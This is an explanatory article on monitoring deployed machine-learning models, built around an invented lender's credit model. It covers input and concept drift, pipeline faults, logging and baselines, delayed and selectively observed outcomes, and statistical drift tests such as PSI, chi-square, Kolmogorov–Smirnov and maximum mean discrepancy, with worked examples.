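# Automated monitoring of deployed machine-learning models: drift detection, coverage metrics and the limits of dashboards

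## What is monitored and how deployed models go wrong

Machine-learning monitoring means measuring a model after its release to check whether it still works as intended. A machine-learning model is a function whose parameters a computer has fitted to past examples. It might, for example, estimate the probability of default from the details of a loan application, or generate text in response to a question. The model is deployed once an organisation feeds it live data and acts on its outputs. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, distinguishes the model from the system around it, which consists of the data sources, the code that turns raw records into inputs, the servers, the application that uses the predictions, and the people who run all of this.

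Ordinary software tends to fail visibly. A server stops responding or a program throws an error, and the tools that track availability and response time detect it. A model can fail without any of these signs. Suppose a loan model receives an income of zero for an applicant who earns 3,000 a month, because an upstream table has lost a column. The model still returns a number between 0 and 1, in the right format and within milliseconds. The number is wrong, but no code can check it because nobody yet knows whether the applicant will repay. Naveed and colleagues call such cases silent failures, in which the system stays available and its responses are technically valid while their quality falls.

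### A lender's model

The example throughout is an invented lender whose model scores 10,000 loan applications a week. The lender approves applicants whose estimated risk is low enough, and learns whether each borrower has defaulted twelve months after paying out the loan. This true outcome, or label, lets the lender check the original prediction, and the twelve-month wait is called the label delay. Rejected applicants never produce a true outcome, and approved applicants are not a random sample of all applicants. By the time the first week's loans are twelve months old, the model has scored about 520,000 applications, and the lender has had no final outcomes to check any of them against.

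Real lenders work under similar or worse conditions. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses the 2012 public files of the American company LendingClub, which hold 390,644 applications. The company issued 53,367 loans, and 8,644 of them defaulted. The other 337,277 applications, 86 per cent of the total, have no repayment outcome. A German bank in *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants and had few bad outcomes to learn from, with 169 defaults.

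*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) puts the delay before outcomes are known at 12 to 36 months for credit scoring and 30 to 180 days for fraud. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives months to years for insurance claims and years for some clinical predictions. It gives only several days for most card transactions, assuming that a transaction is legitimate if the customer has not complained by then.

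If the lender is an American bank, its supervisors also issue guidance on managing model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other federal regulators, replaced guidance from 2011. The Federal Reserve expects it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

### Four sources of trouble

Some notation helps here. Let X stand for the inputs to the model and Y for the true outcome. P(X) is the distribution of the inputs, that is, how often each combination of income, debt and credit history turns up. P(Y|X) is the probability of each outcome given those inputs. Training fits the model to the P(Y|X) of the past, using cases drawn from the P(X) of the past. After release, things can go wrong in four ways:

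- The population changes, so P(X) moves. The lender advertises to students, and the share of applicants with short credit histories doubles. This is input drift.
- The relation between inputs and outcomes changes, so P(Y|X) moves. Unemployment rises, and people with the same income and the same history default more often than they used to. This is concept drift.
- A pipeline fault corrupts the recorded inputs. A credit bureau renames a field, and the lender's software writes down every applicant's existing debt as zero.
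- Someone changes the system itself: the model, its settings, the servers or, where a language model reads the applicants' payslips, the prompt. An engineer moves the model to new servers and loads last year's version by mistake.

These causes can be hard to tell apart in the data. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) distinguish the true inputs X from the recorded inputs X\* and treat the pipeline as a separate mechanism, P(X\*|X), that can change even when the population doesn't. Their example is a music streaming service whose model predicts which users will stop subscribing, partly from how active they are. If people listen less, recorded activity falls and more of them leave. But recorded activity also falls if a join fails, so that the software can't match some users to their listening records and fills in zeros instead.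 Those users are as active as before and no more likely to leave. A chart of average activity can show the same decline in both cases.

The failed join can also look like concept drift. Before the fault, users with zero recorded activity had stopped listening and were likely to leave. Afterwards, the zero-activity group includes many contented listeners, so a smaller proportion of it leaves. Anyone who compares outcomes with recorded inputs will conclude that the relation has changed, because P(Y|X\*) is different even though P(Y|X) is not. A broken join calls for repairing the table, whereas a changed population may call for retraining or recalibrating the model. An engineer who retrains on the faulty records will fit the model to the fault, and may have to retrain it again once the join is repaired.

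Leest and colleagues hold the model fixed, so their scheme does not cover problems caused by a new release. Such problems may not affect the inputs or their relation to the outcomes. The lender running last year's model on its new servers receives the same sort of applicants as the week before, and they will repay at the same rate. The best evidence of this kind of problem is a dated record of who changed what.

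### Drift and degradation

Drift is a change in a distribution, while performance degradation is a fall in the quality of the model's outputs. People confuse the two because the lender can measure input drift today but must wait a year to measure degradation, so drift comes to be used as a substitute.

Input drift is only loosely connected to the error rate. Suppose the model misjudges 2 per cent of applicants with long credit histories and 10 per cent of those with short ones, and that the mix is 80 to 20. The overall error rate is then 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 per cent. If the student campaign shifts the mix to 50 to 50, the error rate rises to 6 per cent, even though the rate within each group hasn't changed. If a different campaign attracts older customers and the mix becomes 95 to 5, the error rate falls to 2.4 per cent. A sensitive enough test would flag input drift in both cases, but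 only the student campaign makes the error rate worse.

Inputs can also drift in real data without a measurable loss of performance. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) describes a fraud classifier trained on records from an early period and tested, under input drift, on four later windows of 59,054 cases each. The share of fraud ranged from 3.13 to 4.32 per cent. Performance fell by 0.0041 in one window, which was not statistically significant, and rose slightly in the other three. The paper notes that this does not prove the relation between inputs and fraud stayed the same, but a further test also found no sign of concept drift.

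Even concept drift can be harmless. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) simulated a change aimed directly at the outcome, which lowered accuracy on data from two of the causal structures but barely affected it on linear data from another. Something similar might happen at the lender. If the risk of a group of very safe applicants rises from 1 to 2 per cent, approving them may still be the right decision, although the model's estimate is now half the true risk. Whether that counts as degradation depends on whether the lender uses the model only to approve or reject applicants or also to set interest rates.

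The reverse case, degradation without input drift, is more dangerous for anyone who monitors only the inputs. When unemployment rises, the next 10,000 applicants may report the same incomes and debts as the last 10,000, because most of those who will lose their jobs have not lost them yet. The input charts stay flat while the predictions get worse. In the same simulations, one kind of change looked much like another in the inputs, and its effect on the outcome appeared only in the conditional distributions and the model's accuracy.

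The size of a drift also gives little guidance about the size of the damage. Leest and colleagues note that practitioners rely on drift and data-quality metrics even though these correlate weakly with performance loss. A failed join that blanks out a whole group of columns might have little effect, while a short delay in refreshing another input could do serious damage. The damage depends on how heavily the model relies on the affected input, and for which cases.

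### The parts of a monitor

An automated monitor has six parts, however elaborate the product that contains them. Here they are for a very simple monitor at the lender.

| Part | What it is | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | The quantity the monitor records | Whether the income field is blank |
| Baseline | The data that stand for normal | Four past weeks of accepted performance |
| Statistic | The number that compares current data with the baseline | This week's share of blanks minus the baseline share |
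| Threshold | The value at which the monitor reacts | 3 percentage points |
| Alert | The message and its recipient | A page to the data engineer on duty |
| Response | What people or software then do | Repair the feed and rescore the affected applications |

The past four weeks are the baseline window, and the week being checked is the current window. If 2 per cent of incomes were blank in the baseline window and 900 of this week's 10,000 (9 per cent) are blank, the statistic is 9 − 2 = 7 percentage points and the engineer gets a page. Other statistics, such as the population stability index, compare whole distributions instead of a single share, but they are used in the same way.

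Someone has to choose each part, and one poor choice can make the others useless. If the fault had already been present in the four baseline weeks, the statistic would be close to zero and the monitor would not raise an alarm. It would not raise one with a threshold of 8 points either. With a threshold of a tenth of a point, it would raise false alarms in most weeks, and the engineer would learn to ignore them.

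Naveed and colleagues describe the same process as a sequence of activities: define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond. Their sequence includes a step missing from the table, in which someone works out what an alert means before responding to it. In the systems they reviewed, software does most of the detecting and alerting, while people still do much of the setup and most of the investigating. The most frequently reported difficulty, mentioned in 31 sources, is locating the cause of a problem among interdependent components.

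A dashboard displays summary metrics over time, usually with the thresholds marked. Unlike an alert, it helps only if someone looks at it. In manual review, people read or re-check individual cases. For example, a credit officer might take forty of last week's applications and compare the original payslips with the data the model received. The officer may notice that the recorded debts are all zero. A dashboard would show this only if someone had chosen to plot debts. In an audit, people who don't run the system carry out a planned examination of it to answer a stated question. The lender's auditors might ask whether the model treats applicants from two regions alike, and they would choose their own sample and measure.

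### What practitioners report

In March 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency, published a survey of the field, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The report defines post-deployment as the period after a system enters at least partial working operation, and monitoring as any measurement in that period, continuous or not. It restricts this to the system and the components that interact with it directly, which excludes such things as economic trends. The definition covers dashboards, manual review and arguably audits. One participant in the report's workshops asked how monitoring differed from an audit, and the report lists the question as open.

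Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether it runs consistently across its infrastructure. The loan model with the missing income column would pass an operational check but fail a functional one. Human factors monitoring examines how people and the system interact, including whether its outputs are transparent and of high quality. Security monitoring looks for exposure to attacks and misuse. Compliance monitoring checks whether the system follows laws, standards and guidelines. Large-scale impacts monitoring looks for wide downstream effects on people. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. Drift, pipeline faults and late outcomes fall mostly under functionality.

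The evidence behind the report is qualitative. NIST staff held three workshops in April and May 2025: one for federal agencies, one for a small group of invited outsiders and a large one for members of its AI consortium. About 200 external experts took part. The staff also collected 87 papers, starting from 23 and following citations and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme, working from notes because nobody recorded the sessions. The report is a good guide to what practitioners find difficult, with an emphasis on generative AI, but it doesn't measure how often monitors fail.

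Above all, the practitioners lacked a benchmark for their own monitoring. One attendee spoke of "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against", and others did not know whether anyone had assessed the commercial tools or what to do once a monitor found an anomaly. Under functionality, the report lists missing baselines and thresholds as gaps, and lists the shortage of reliable true outcomes and the difficulty of detecting drift as barriers.

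Eight months later, Naveed and colleagues found much the same in their review of published sources. Nine sources cited a lack of standards, and only two proposed even a partial remedy. Of the 78 sources that presented a monitoring method or tool, 24 reported an offline or controlled evaluation and nine reported an evaluation in live production. The other 45, mostly vendors' websites, reported no formal evaluation.

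## Choosing what to record and what to compare it with

The lender has to decide what data to save long before it can use most of it. If the software does not store an application's inputs on the day the application arrives, the lender cannot reliably reconstruct them a year later, when the borrower has defaulted and it wants to know why the model scored the loan as safe.

### What to log

The basic unit is one record per prediction, with an identifier that lets the lender attach the outcome later.

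| Field | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Inputs, exactly as the model received them | Telling a pipeline fault from a change in the applicants |
| Score, and any separate measure of confidence | Seeing movement that has not yet altered any decision |
| Decision, and the cut-off in force | Knowing which applicants can produce an outcome |
| Version of the model, prompt and settings | Tying a change in behaviour to a release |
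| Server and time | Finding a fault that affects only part of the traffic |
| True outcome, when it arrived and how the lender learned it | Calculating error rates and correcting them for missing outcomes |

Saving the live model's inputs is useful even if the lender still has the application form, because one piece of code often prepares old records for training while another prepares live applications, and the two can disagree. Suppose the training code leaves an unknown income blank and the live code writes zero. The live model then treats people with unknown incomes as people with none. Engineers call the resulting gap in performance training-serving skew. In *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide published by Google, Zinkevich advises engineers to save the inputs used in live operation and train on those. Felipe Almeida, describing practice at the digital bank Nubank, adds that engineers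 must be able to regenerate the training data on demand so that they can compare the two versions. A course page from Google suggests measuring how many inputs disagree and, for each one, the share of cases affected.

Recalculating a model's inputs later doesn't replace recording them when the model runs. If a credit bureau reported a borrower's debt as zero and has since corrected its records, recalculation will give the correct debt and leave no record of the zero the model received.

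The version and server fields matter most when a fault affects only some of the traffic. Suppose the lender has ten servers and an engineer loads last year's model on one of them. The current model approves 60 per cent of applicants and the old one 70 per cent, so the overall approval rate rises to 61 per cent. With 10,000 applications a week, chance typically moves that rate by about half a point, so a one-point rise is easy to dismiss. If the lender splits the same records by server, it finds nine servers near 60 per cent and one near 70, a gap far too large to be chance. Without a server or version field, the lender can't make this comparison or work out which 1,000 applicants a week need rescoring.

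The software should stamp each prediction with the model version it actually loaded, for instance using a fingerprint calculated from the model file. A manual release record won't reveal that an engineer loaded the wrong file, because the engineer probably wrote down the right one. Naveed and colleagues also recommend shared identifiers that link each request to every data transformation, model call and tool involved, and to the eventual outcome. Such logs contain personal data, which limits who may read them.

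### The baseline

The training data are a poor baseline for the lender because they include only approved applicants, the only ones with a known outcome, whereas the live data include everyone who applies. The two therefore differ before anything has drifted. Held-out data, which are past cases not used in training, give a fairer error rate but come from the same source. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, warns that tests on such data almost always overstate real-world performance. A lender that takes the held-out error rate as normal may conclude that its model deteriorated in the first week. A recent period of live operation avoids both problems, but someone has to establish that the model was working well at the time.

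The baseline can stay fixed or move forward with the data. *No Free Lunch But A Cheaper Supper* (2019) defines a fixed reference group as the observations from a probationary period, and a landmark window as all observations since a chosen date. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), which describes a drift monitor for online retail, compares each window in one dataset with the window just before it. In another dataset, it compares successive batches with a fixed set from before the drift, which takes much less computing.

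The choice matters most when a model declines slowly. Suppose the lender has a second model that reads incomes from payslips. Clerks check a random sample of its readings every week, so the lender knows its accuracy within days. Accuracy starts at 96 per cent and falls by half a percentage point a week. The monitor raises an alert when accuracy is more than two points below the baseline.

| Baseline | Gap in week 4 | Gap in week 8 | Gap in week 26 | First alert |
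|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 0, fixed | 2 | 4 | 13 | Week 5 |
| All earlier weeks since week 0 | 1.25 | 2.25 | 6.75 | Week 8 |
| Previous four weeks | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | Never |
| Previous week | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Never |

After half a year the model has lost 13 points, and neither rolling monitor has raised an alert, because their baselines have fallen along with the accuracy. If the model loses r points a week and the baseline is the previous k weeks, the gap between accuracy and baseline settles at r(k + 1)/2. The lender would need a rolling baseline of at least eight weeks to detect this decline.

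Rolling baselines are still good at catching sudden breaks, and they adapt to changes the lender has accepted. A fixed baseline from March might flag Christmas borrowing every December. A lender can reasonably run both, using the rolling baseline to catch breaks and the fixed one to catch slow decline.

Even a fixed baseline needs replacing eventually. Naveed and colleagues recommend reviewing baselines and thresholds after any change to the model, pipeline, prompt or policy. But replacing a baseline without comparing the new one with the old hides any decline between them, just as a rolling window does. If the lender reset the payslip baseline this way every 13 weeks, each reset would hide a 6.5-point decline.

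Choosing the length of the current window is another compromise. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes that small windows are better at catching sudden drift but may miss gradual change, while large ones may miss rapid drift. Small windows are also noisy. The monitor for blank incomes has a baseline of 2 per cent and a threshold of 3 points. With about 60 applications an hour, at least four would have blank incomes by chance in roughly one hour in thirty, which is enough to trigger an alert. That makes five or six false alarms a week. A weekly window would produce almost none, but if a fault blanked an extra 20 per cent of incomes for a single day, the week's figure would rise by only 2.9 points, too little to trigger an alert.

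### Which outcomes come back

Delay can also bias the lender's data, because good and bad outcomes can arrive at different speeds. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured the delay in a working fraud-detection system. Only 1 per cent of the compromised cards had been blocked an hour after the first fraud, and 30 per cent after a day. Most were blocked within a week to ten days. An analyst who assumed after one day that every unblocked card was free of fraud would miss about 70 per cent of the compromised ones.

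Loans have the same problem over a longer period. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, studied Spanish micro-loans, which counted as bad after at least three consecutive months of delinquency. Under that rule a two-month-old loan cannot be bad yet, so recent loans will look safer than old ones unless the lender compares loans of the same age.

Waiting won't reveal what would have happened if rejected applicants had been accepted. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for cases where an earlier decision determines which outcomes are observed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where detention before trial prevents anyone from learning what the defendant would have done if released. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists further cases in laboratory testing, child welfare,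 hiring and financial auditing.

Monedo, the company that supplied the Spanish data, had approved 1,967 applications at random, so Kozodoi and colleagues could measure the effect directly. Of the loans approved normally, 39 per cent went bad, compared with 66 per cent of those approved at random. They also used a simulation to estimate the share of bad loans that a model would approve. The share appeared to be 1.4 per cent when the model was tested on previously accepted applicants, but was about 21 per cent on a representative sample. The first test was too easy because earlier models had already removed most of the risky applicants.

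Approving applicants at random is the most direct remedy, but about 1,300 of the loans Monedo made this way went bad. Kozodoi and colleagues propose a cheaper method. They randomly assign outcomes to rejected applicants based on an existing model's risk estimates, repeat this many times, and average the results. On Monedo's data, this reduced the typical error in the estimated AUC from 0.123 to 0.011. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random bad borrower as riskier than a random good one. In the simulation, the method reduced the error in the estimated bad-loan rate only from 0.20 to 0.09, so it does not fully replace real outcomes.

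Missing outcomes can also make a good model look bad, and a hospital might withdraw it as a result. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, trained models on hospital records to predict the results of three laboratory tests, so that doctors could skip tests with predictable results. They then simulated deployment by deleting the result wherever the model would have advised against the test. This removed the easy cases, and the measured AUC fell by up to 20 per cent although the models had not changed.

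Their solution was to withhold a small random share of the alerts, say 5 per cent, and count each withheld case 20 times to stand in for the cases whose results are missing. The weighted estimates recovered the true AUC but became noisier as the share of withheld alerts shrank.

Corbin and colleagues also found that which metrics are misestimated depends on why outcomes are missing. In a simpler simulation, a model with a true accuracy of 75 per cent had a measured accuracy of 63 per cent when hard cases were more likely to have recorded outcomes, and 85 per cent when easy cases were. Its calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, was still estimated correctly. When the chance of recording an outcome depended on the outcome itself, the AUC estimate was correct but the calibration estimate was not.

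A third bias arises when people check only the cases that a model has flagged. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes how, in fraud detection, an alert triggers the investigation that produces the label. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) adds that investigators can check only a limited number of alerts, and that fraud without an alert may go undetected unless the customer reports it.

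Suppose a model at the lender flags 200 of 10,000 applications as possibly forged, and investigators find that 120 of them are. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 60 per cent. Sensitivity, the share of all forgeries that the model flags, seems to be 100 per cent because nobody has checked the unflagged applications. The investigators then check a random 490 of those 9,800 applications and find four forgeries. Each application in the sample represents 20 unflagged ones, so the model has probably missed about 80 forgeries, and its sensitivity is nearer 120/200, or 60 per cent. Pooling all the checked applications without this weighting would give 120/124, or 97 per cent.

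Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, measured this error for algorithms that search medical records. Across 162 simulated scenarios, pooling the checked cases overstated sensitivity by 0.129 on average. It understated specificity, the share of negative cases that the algorithm correctly leaves unflagged, by 0.381. Precision was unaffected because reviewers had checked every flagged case. Weighting the sample removed nearly all the bias.

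The corrected figure can still be imprecise. If a sample of 490 contains four forgeries, the total number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 200, so sensitivity could be between roughly 37 and 85 per cent. Tang and colleagues found a similar spread with real records of breast cancer recurrence. Estimates from reviewing 125 unflagged charts mostly fell between 45 and 87 per cent, when the true sensitivity was 63 per cent.

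The weighting also assumes that the unflagged cases chosen for checking are a random sample. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) treats the unchecked outcomes as missing data and says that choosing a correction requires knowing why they are missing. If investigators pick unflagged applications on a hunch and don't record their reasons, the lender cannot work out the weights. In medicine the choice is rarely random. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, a review of methods for assessing thyroid nodules, found non-random selection to be the most frequent source of bias, because tissue results generally existed only for nodules that surgeons had removed.

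### What existing monitors cover

Most published monitors observe only part of the system. The 94 sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues comprise 37 academic publications and 57 items of grey literature, 39 of them websites for monitoring tools. The review sorts what they monitor into five layers:

- preprocessing, which prepares the data
- inference, where the model produces its output
- the agentic layer, in which a language model plans steps and uses tools
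- the serving infrastructure of computers and networks
- the application and the business around it

No source covers all five layers, and only eight cover four. Five is a slightly unfair standard for monitors of models like the lender's, which have no agentic layer, so those monitors could cover four at most. But most sources cover far fewer than four. Inference receives the most attention and infrastructure the least.

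Only two sources report monitoring concept drift, while drift in inputs and in predictions is among the most common targets. The gap is partly due to classification, because the review counts predictive performance separately, and a monitor that compares predictions with true outcomes may detect the effects of concept drift without being labelled as a concept drift monitor. Both kinds of monitoring require true outcomes, however, and 15 sources report missing or delayed outcomes as a problem.

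People choose the metrics and define the rules for valid data largely by hand, while software gives some help with baselines and thresholds. These decisions matter more because software does most of the detecting, and an automatic detector can use a badly chosen baseline for months before anyone examines it.

There is little evidence that these monitors work in practice. Of the 78 sources presenting an approach or tool, only nine tested it in live production and 45 included no formal evaluation. Of those 45, 42 are grey literature. The evidence is especially thin for generative AI, where 33 of the 50 sources are tool websites.

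These figures describe only the literature on production systems, because Naveed and colleagues excluded methods with no sign of real-world use, even those tested on benchmarks. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), an earlier review by most of the same team, had no such restriction and found 136 studies, 100 of them from the formal literature. The newer review did not grade the quality of its sources. Two researchers each extracted the data from half of them, so some of the smaller counts might change with a different reader.

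## Testing inputs and outputs for drift

A drift test compares the distribution of a quantity in the current window with its distribution in the baseline window. The quantity is usually one of the model's inputs or its score, both of which the lender has on the day of the application.

### Comparing one input

Suppose the lender divides the incomes in its baseline window into four bands with a quarter of the applicants in each. This week the shares, from the lowest band to the highest, are 30, 28, 22 and 20 per cent. Banks usually summarise such a change with the population stability index (PSI). For each band, the lender subtracts the baseline share q from the current share p, multiplies the difference by the natural logarithm of p/q, and adds up the results:

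PSI = Σ (p − q) ln(p/q)

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so a rise in one band can't cancel a fall in another.

Pearson's chi-square statistic uses counts instead of shares. If nothing had changed, the lender would expect 2,500 of its 10,000 applicants in each band. It squares the gap between the observed count O and the expected count E, divides by E, and again adds up the results:

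χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

| Income band | Baseline | Current | Contribution to PSI | Contribution to chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 30% | 0.0091 | 100 |
| Second | 25% | 28% | 0.0034 | 36 |
| Third | 25% | 22% | 0.0038 | 36 |
| Highest | 25% | 20% | 0.0112 | 100 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.0275 | 272 |

A PSI of about 0.028 is well below 0.1, the customary limit for taking no action. A chi-square of 272, however, is very strong evidence of drift. With four bands, the statistic has three degrees of freedom and would exceed 7.8 only one time in twenty if there were no drift. Both results can hold because PSI measures the size of the change, while chi-square measures the strength of the evidence that anything changed. If the lender had only 100 applicants with the same shares, PSI would still be 0.028, but chi-square would be 2.72, which it would exceed by chance about 44 per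 cent of the time.

This calculation treats the baseline shares as exact. Allowing for sampling error in a baseline of 40,000 applicants lowers chi-square to about 218, which makes no practical difference. With 10,000 cases a week, almost any real change is statistically significant, so a lender that alerts on significance alone will get alerts about trivial changes. It can avoid most of them by also requiring the change to exceed a minimum size. One measure of size is the overlap, which *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) recommends for its intuitive meaning. The overlap is the sum of the smaller of the baseline and current shares in each band, here 25 + 25 + 22 + 20 = 92 per cent. The other 8 per cent of applicants would have to change bands to restore the baseline.

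PSI, chi-square and the overlap all treat the bands as unordered labels. If 5 per cent of applicants leave the lowest band, the result is the same whether they move to the next band or to the highest. That difference matters for income, and two other comparisons use the order of the bands.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For each window, the lender calculates the share of applicants earning at or below each income. At the tops of the first three bands, these shares rose from 25, 50 and 75 per cent to 30, 58 and 80 per cent, so the largest gap is 8 percentage points. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, the limit is about 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m) for windows of n and m cases. For a baseline of 40,000 and a current window of 10,000, that is 1.5 points.

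The Wasserstein distance adds up the gaps instead of taking the largest. It equals the average amount by which incomes would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If neighbouring bands lie 1,000 apart, the distance is (0.05 + 0.08 + 0.05) × 1,000 = 180. If 5 per cent of applicants had moved from the lowest band to the next, the distance would have been 50, and if they had moved to the highest band, it would have been 150. The KS statistic would have been 5 points in both cases.

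The last of the common measures, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, goes back to unordered bands and solves a technical problem with PSI, which becomes infinite if a band is empty in one window but not the other. It compares each window with m, the average of the two shares:

JS = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot exceed 0.69 when calculated with natural logarithms, and in the example it is 0.0034. Some software reports the square root, 0.059, as the Jensen–Shannon distance, and some uses base-2 logarithms, so a threshold copied from one tool may mean something different in another.

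| Comparison | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| PSI | Banded scores and inputs, especially where a bank has years of past values | Empty bands, and limits that take no account of sample size |
| Chi-square | Categories such as region or loan purpose | Flags trivial changes in large windows |
| Jensen–Shannon | Categories that may appear or vanish | Values have little intuitive meaning |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Continuous inputs and scores | Insensitive to changes among the few most extreme cases |
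| Wasserstein | Quantities whose units mean something, such as income | One income typed with three extra zeros can dominate it |

### The PSI thresholds

Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the usual limits for the population stability index (PSI) to a 1994 book on credit scoring by Lewis, who also named the index. In Lewis's example, a PSI below 0.10 requires no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher one may mean the bank has to rebuild its model. Lewis did not give a statistical test or tie the numbers to any particular amount of harm. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, observed that people were using these limits without reference to the rates of false alarms and missed changes. Alibaba Cloud's *population stability index* page still gives the same two numbers,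 while *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper limit at 0.2.

The rate of false alarms is easy to work out. When nothing has drifted and both windows are reasonably large, PSI behaves approximately like a scaled chi-square variable:

PSI ≈ (1/n + 1/m) × χ² with B − 1 degrees of freedom

Here n and m are the numbers of cases in the two windows, and B is the number of bands. If the baseline is known exactly, the term 1/m disappears, and Potgieter and colleagues use this version. If the windows are the same size, the multiplier is 2/n. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) uses PSI with this multiplier to check whether an online experiment has divided its users evenly.

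Suppose the lender monitors a small region with 200 applications a week and compares each week with the one before, using ten bands. The multiplier is 2/200 = 0.01 and there are nine degrees of freedom, so PSI averages 0.09 even without drift. It exceeds 0.1 when the chi-square variable exceeds 10, which happens about 35 per cent of the time. To keep false alarms to 5 per cent, the lender would need a limit of 0.17. With 10,000 cases in each window, the corresponding limit is 0.0034, about a thirtieth of the customary 0.1.

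The simulations by Potgieter and colleagues show the same dependence on sample size. With a fixed baseline, ten bands and no drift, PSI passed 0.25 in 24 per cent of samples of 50 borrowers. When they added a real shift with a true PSI of 0.1, the measured value passed 0.25 in 55 per cent of samples of 50, but in only 0.03 per cent of samples of 500. After the same change in customers, a bank with fewer borrowers might therefore rebuild its model while a bank with more borrowers leaves its model alone.

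Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran a similar test over time, drawing 30 daily batches from a census dataset with 14 inputs and no drift. With a limit of 0.2 and batches of 50 cases, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days. It raised one on 29 days with 100 cases and on 12 days with 150. It raised fewer than two alarms on average with 200 cases, and none with 300.

In large windows, PSI can instead miss a real change. Suppose the share of the lender's applications with a missing income rises from 2 to 8 per cent, or 600 more a week. PSI is then 0.06 × ln(8/2) + 0.06 × ln(98/92), or about 0.087, which is too low to prompt an investigation under Lewis's rule. A KS or chi-square test would detect the change at once.

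Potgieter and colleagues propose testing whether any band's share has moved by more than a tolerance, δ, the bank chose beforehand, such as five percentage points. Their statistic is chi-square divided by the number of cases, and its critical values depend on the sample size, the number of bands and the tolerance. If concept drift has not changed the default rate within each band, a shift of at most δ in every band's share can change the overall default rate by at most δ times the sum of the bands' default rates. Suppose those rates are 16, 8, 4 and 2 per cent, from the lowest income band to the highest. They add up to 30 per cent, so with a tolerance of five points the overall default rate can change by at most 1.5 points. In the four-band example it rises from 7.5 to about 8.3 per cent.

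A lender with a year of records can also set limits by calculating PSI for every past week in which the model's performance was accepted and placing the limit near the top of those values. This accounts for variation around paydays and holidays, which the formulas leave out because they treat applicants as independent draws from one population.

### Many inputs at once

The lender's model has, say, 50 inputs, and the lender tests each one daily at the 5 per cent level. If the inputs are independent and none has drifted, the chance of a day with no false alarms is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent, so about 92 per cent of days have at least one. In practice, inputs such as income and loan size are correlated, so their false alarms tend to fall on the same days and more days have none, but the average is still 2.5 a day.

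The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. At 0.05/50 = 0.001 per input, the chance of any false alarm on a given day falls to no more than 5 per cent, whether or not the inputs are independent. The correction also makes each test less sensitive. In the region with 200 applications per window, the KS gap needed for an alarm rises from about 14 percentage points to 19. With the lender's full windows of 10,000 and 40,000 applications, it rises only from 1.5 to 2.2 points.

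The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. The lender sorts the 50 p-values and compares the smallest with 0.001, the second smallest with 0.002 and so on. It then finds the last p-value that is below its limit and flags that input and all those before it. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged inputs to 5 per cent, which suits an engineer who can check several inputs but doesn't want to spend most of the effort on false alarms. Neither correction accounts for repeated testing, so daily tests would still produce false alarms on about 18 days a year.

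Singh's experiment provides less clear evidence that such corrections help. The paper reports that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but its detailed results list the same counts with and without it.

Testing inputs one at a time also misses changes in how the inputs relate to each other, and no correction can fix this. Suppose a faulty join attaches each applicant's existing debt to somebody else's application. The distributions of debt and income don't change, so all 50 charts stay flat while the model scores applicants using other people's debts. To detect this, the lender has to compare the joint distribution of the inputs.

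Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) does so by measuring how similar cases are to one another. A function called a kernel gives each pair of cases a similarity, close to 1 if their inputs nearly match and close to 0 if they are far apart. Then:

MMD² = average similarity within the baseline + average similarity within the current window − 2 × average similarity between the windows

If both windows come from the same distribution, cases are on average as similar across windows as within them, and MMD is close to zero. To see how large MMD can get by chance, the lender pools the cases, randomly splits them into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates MMD, repeating the split and calculation several hundred times. The p-value is roughly the share of random splits that give an MMD at least as large as the original. The number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of cases,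 so large windows usually need sampling or an approximation.

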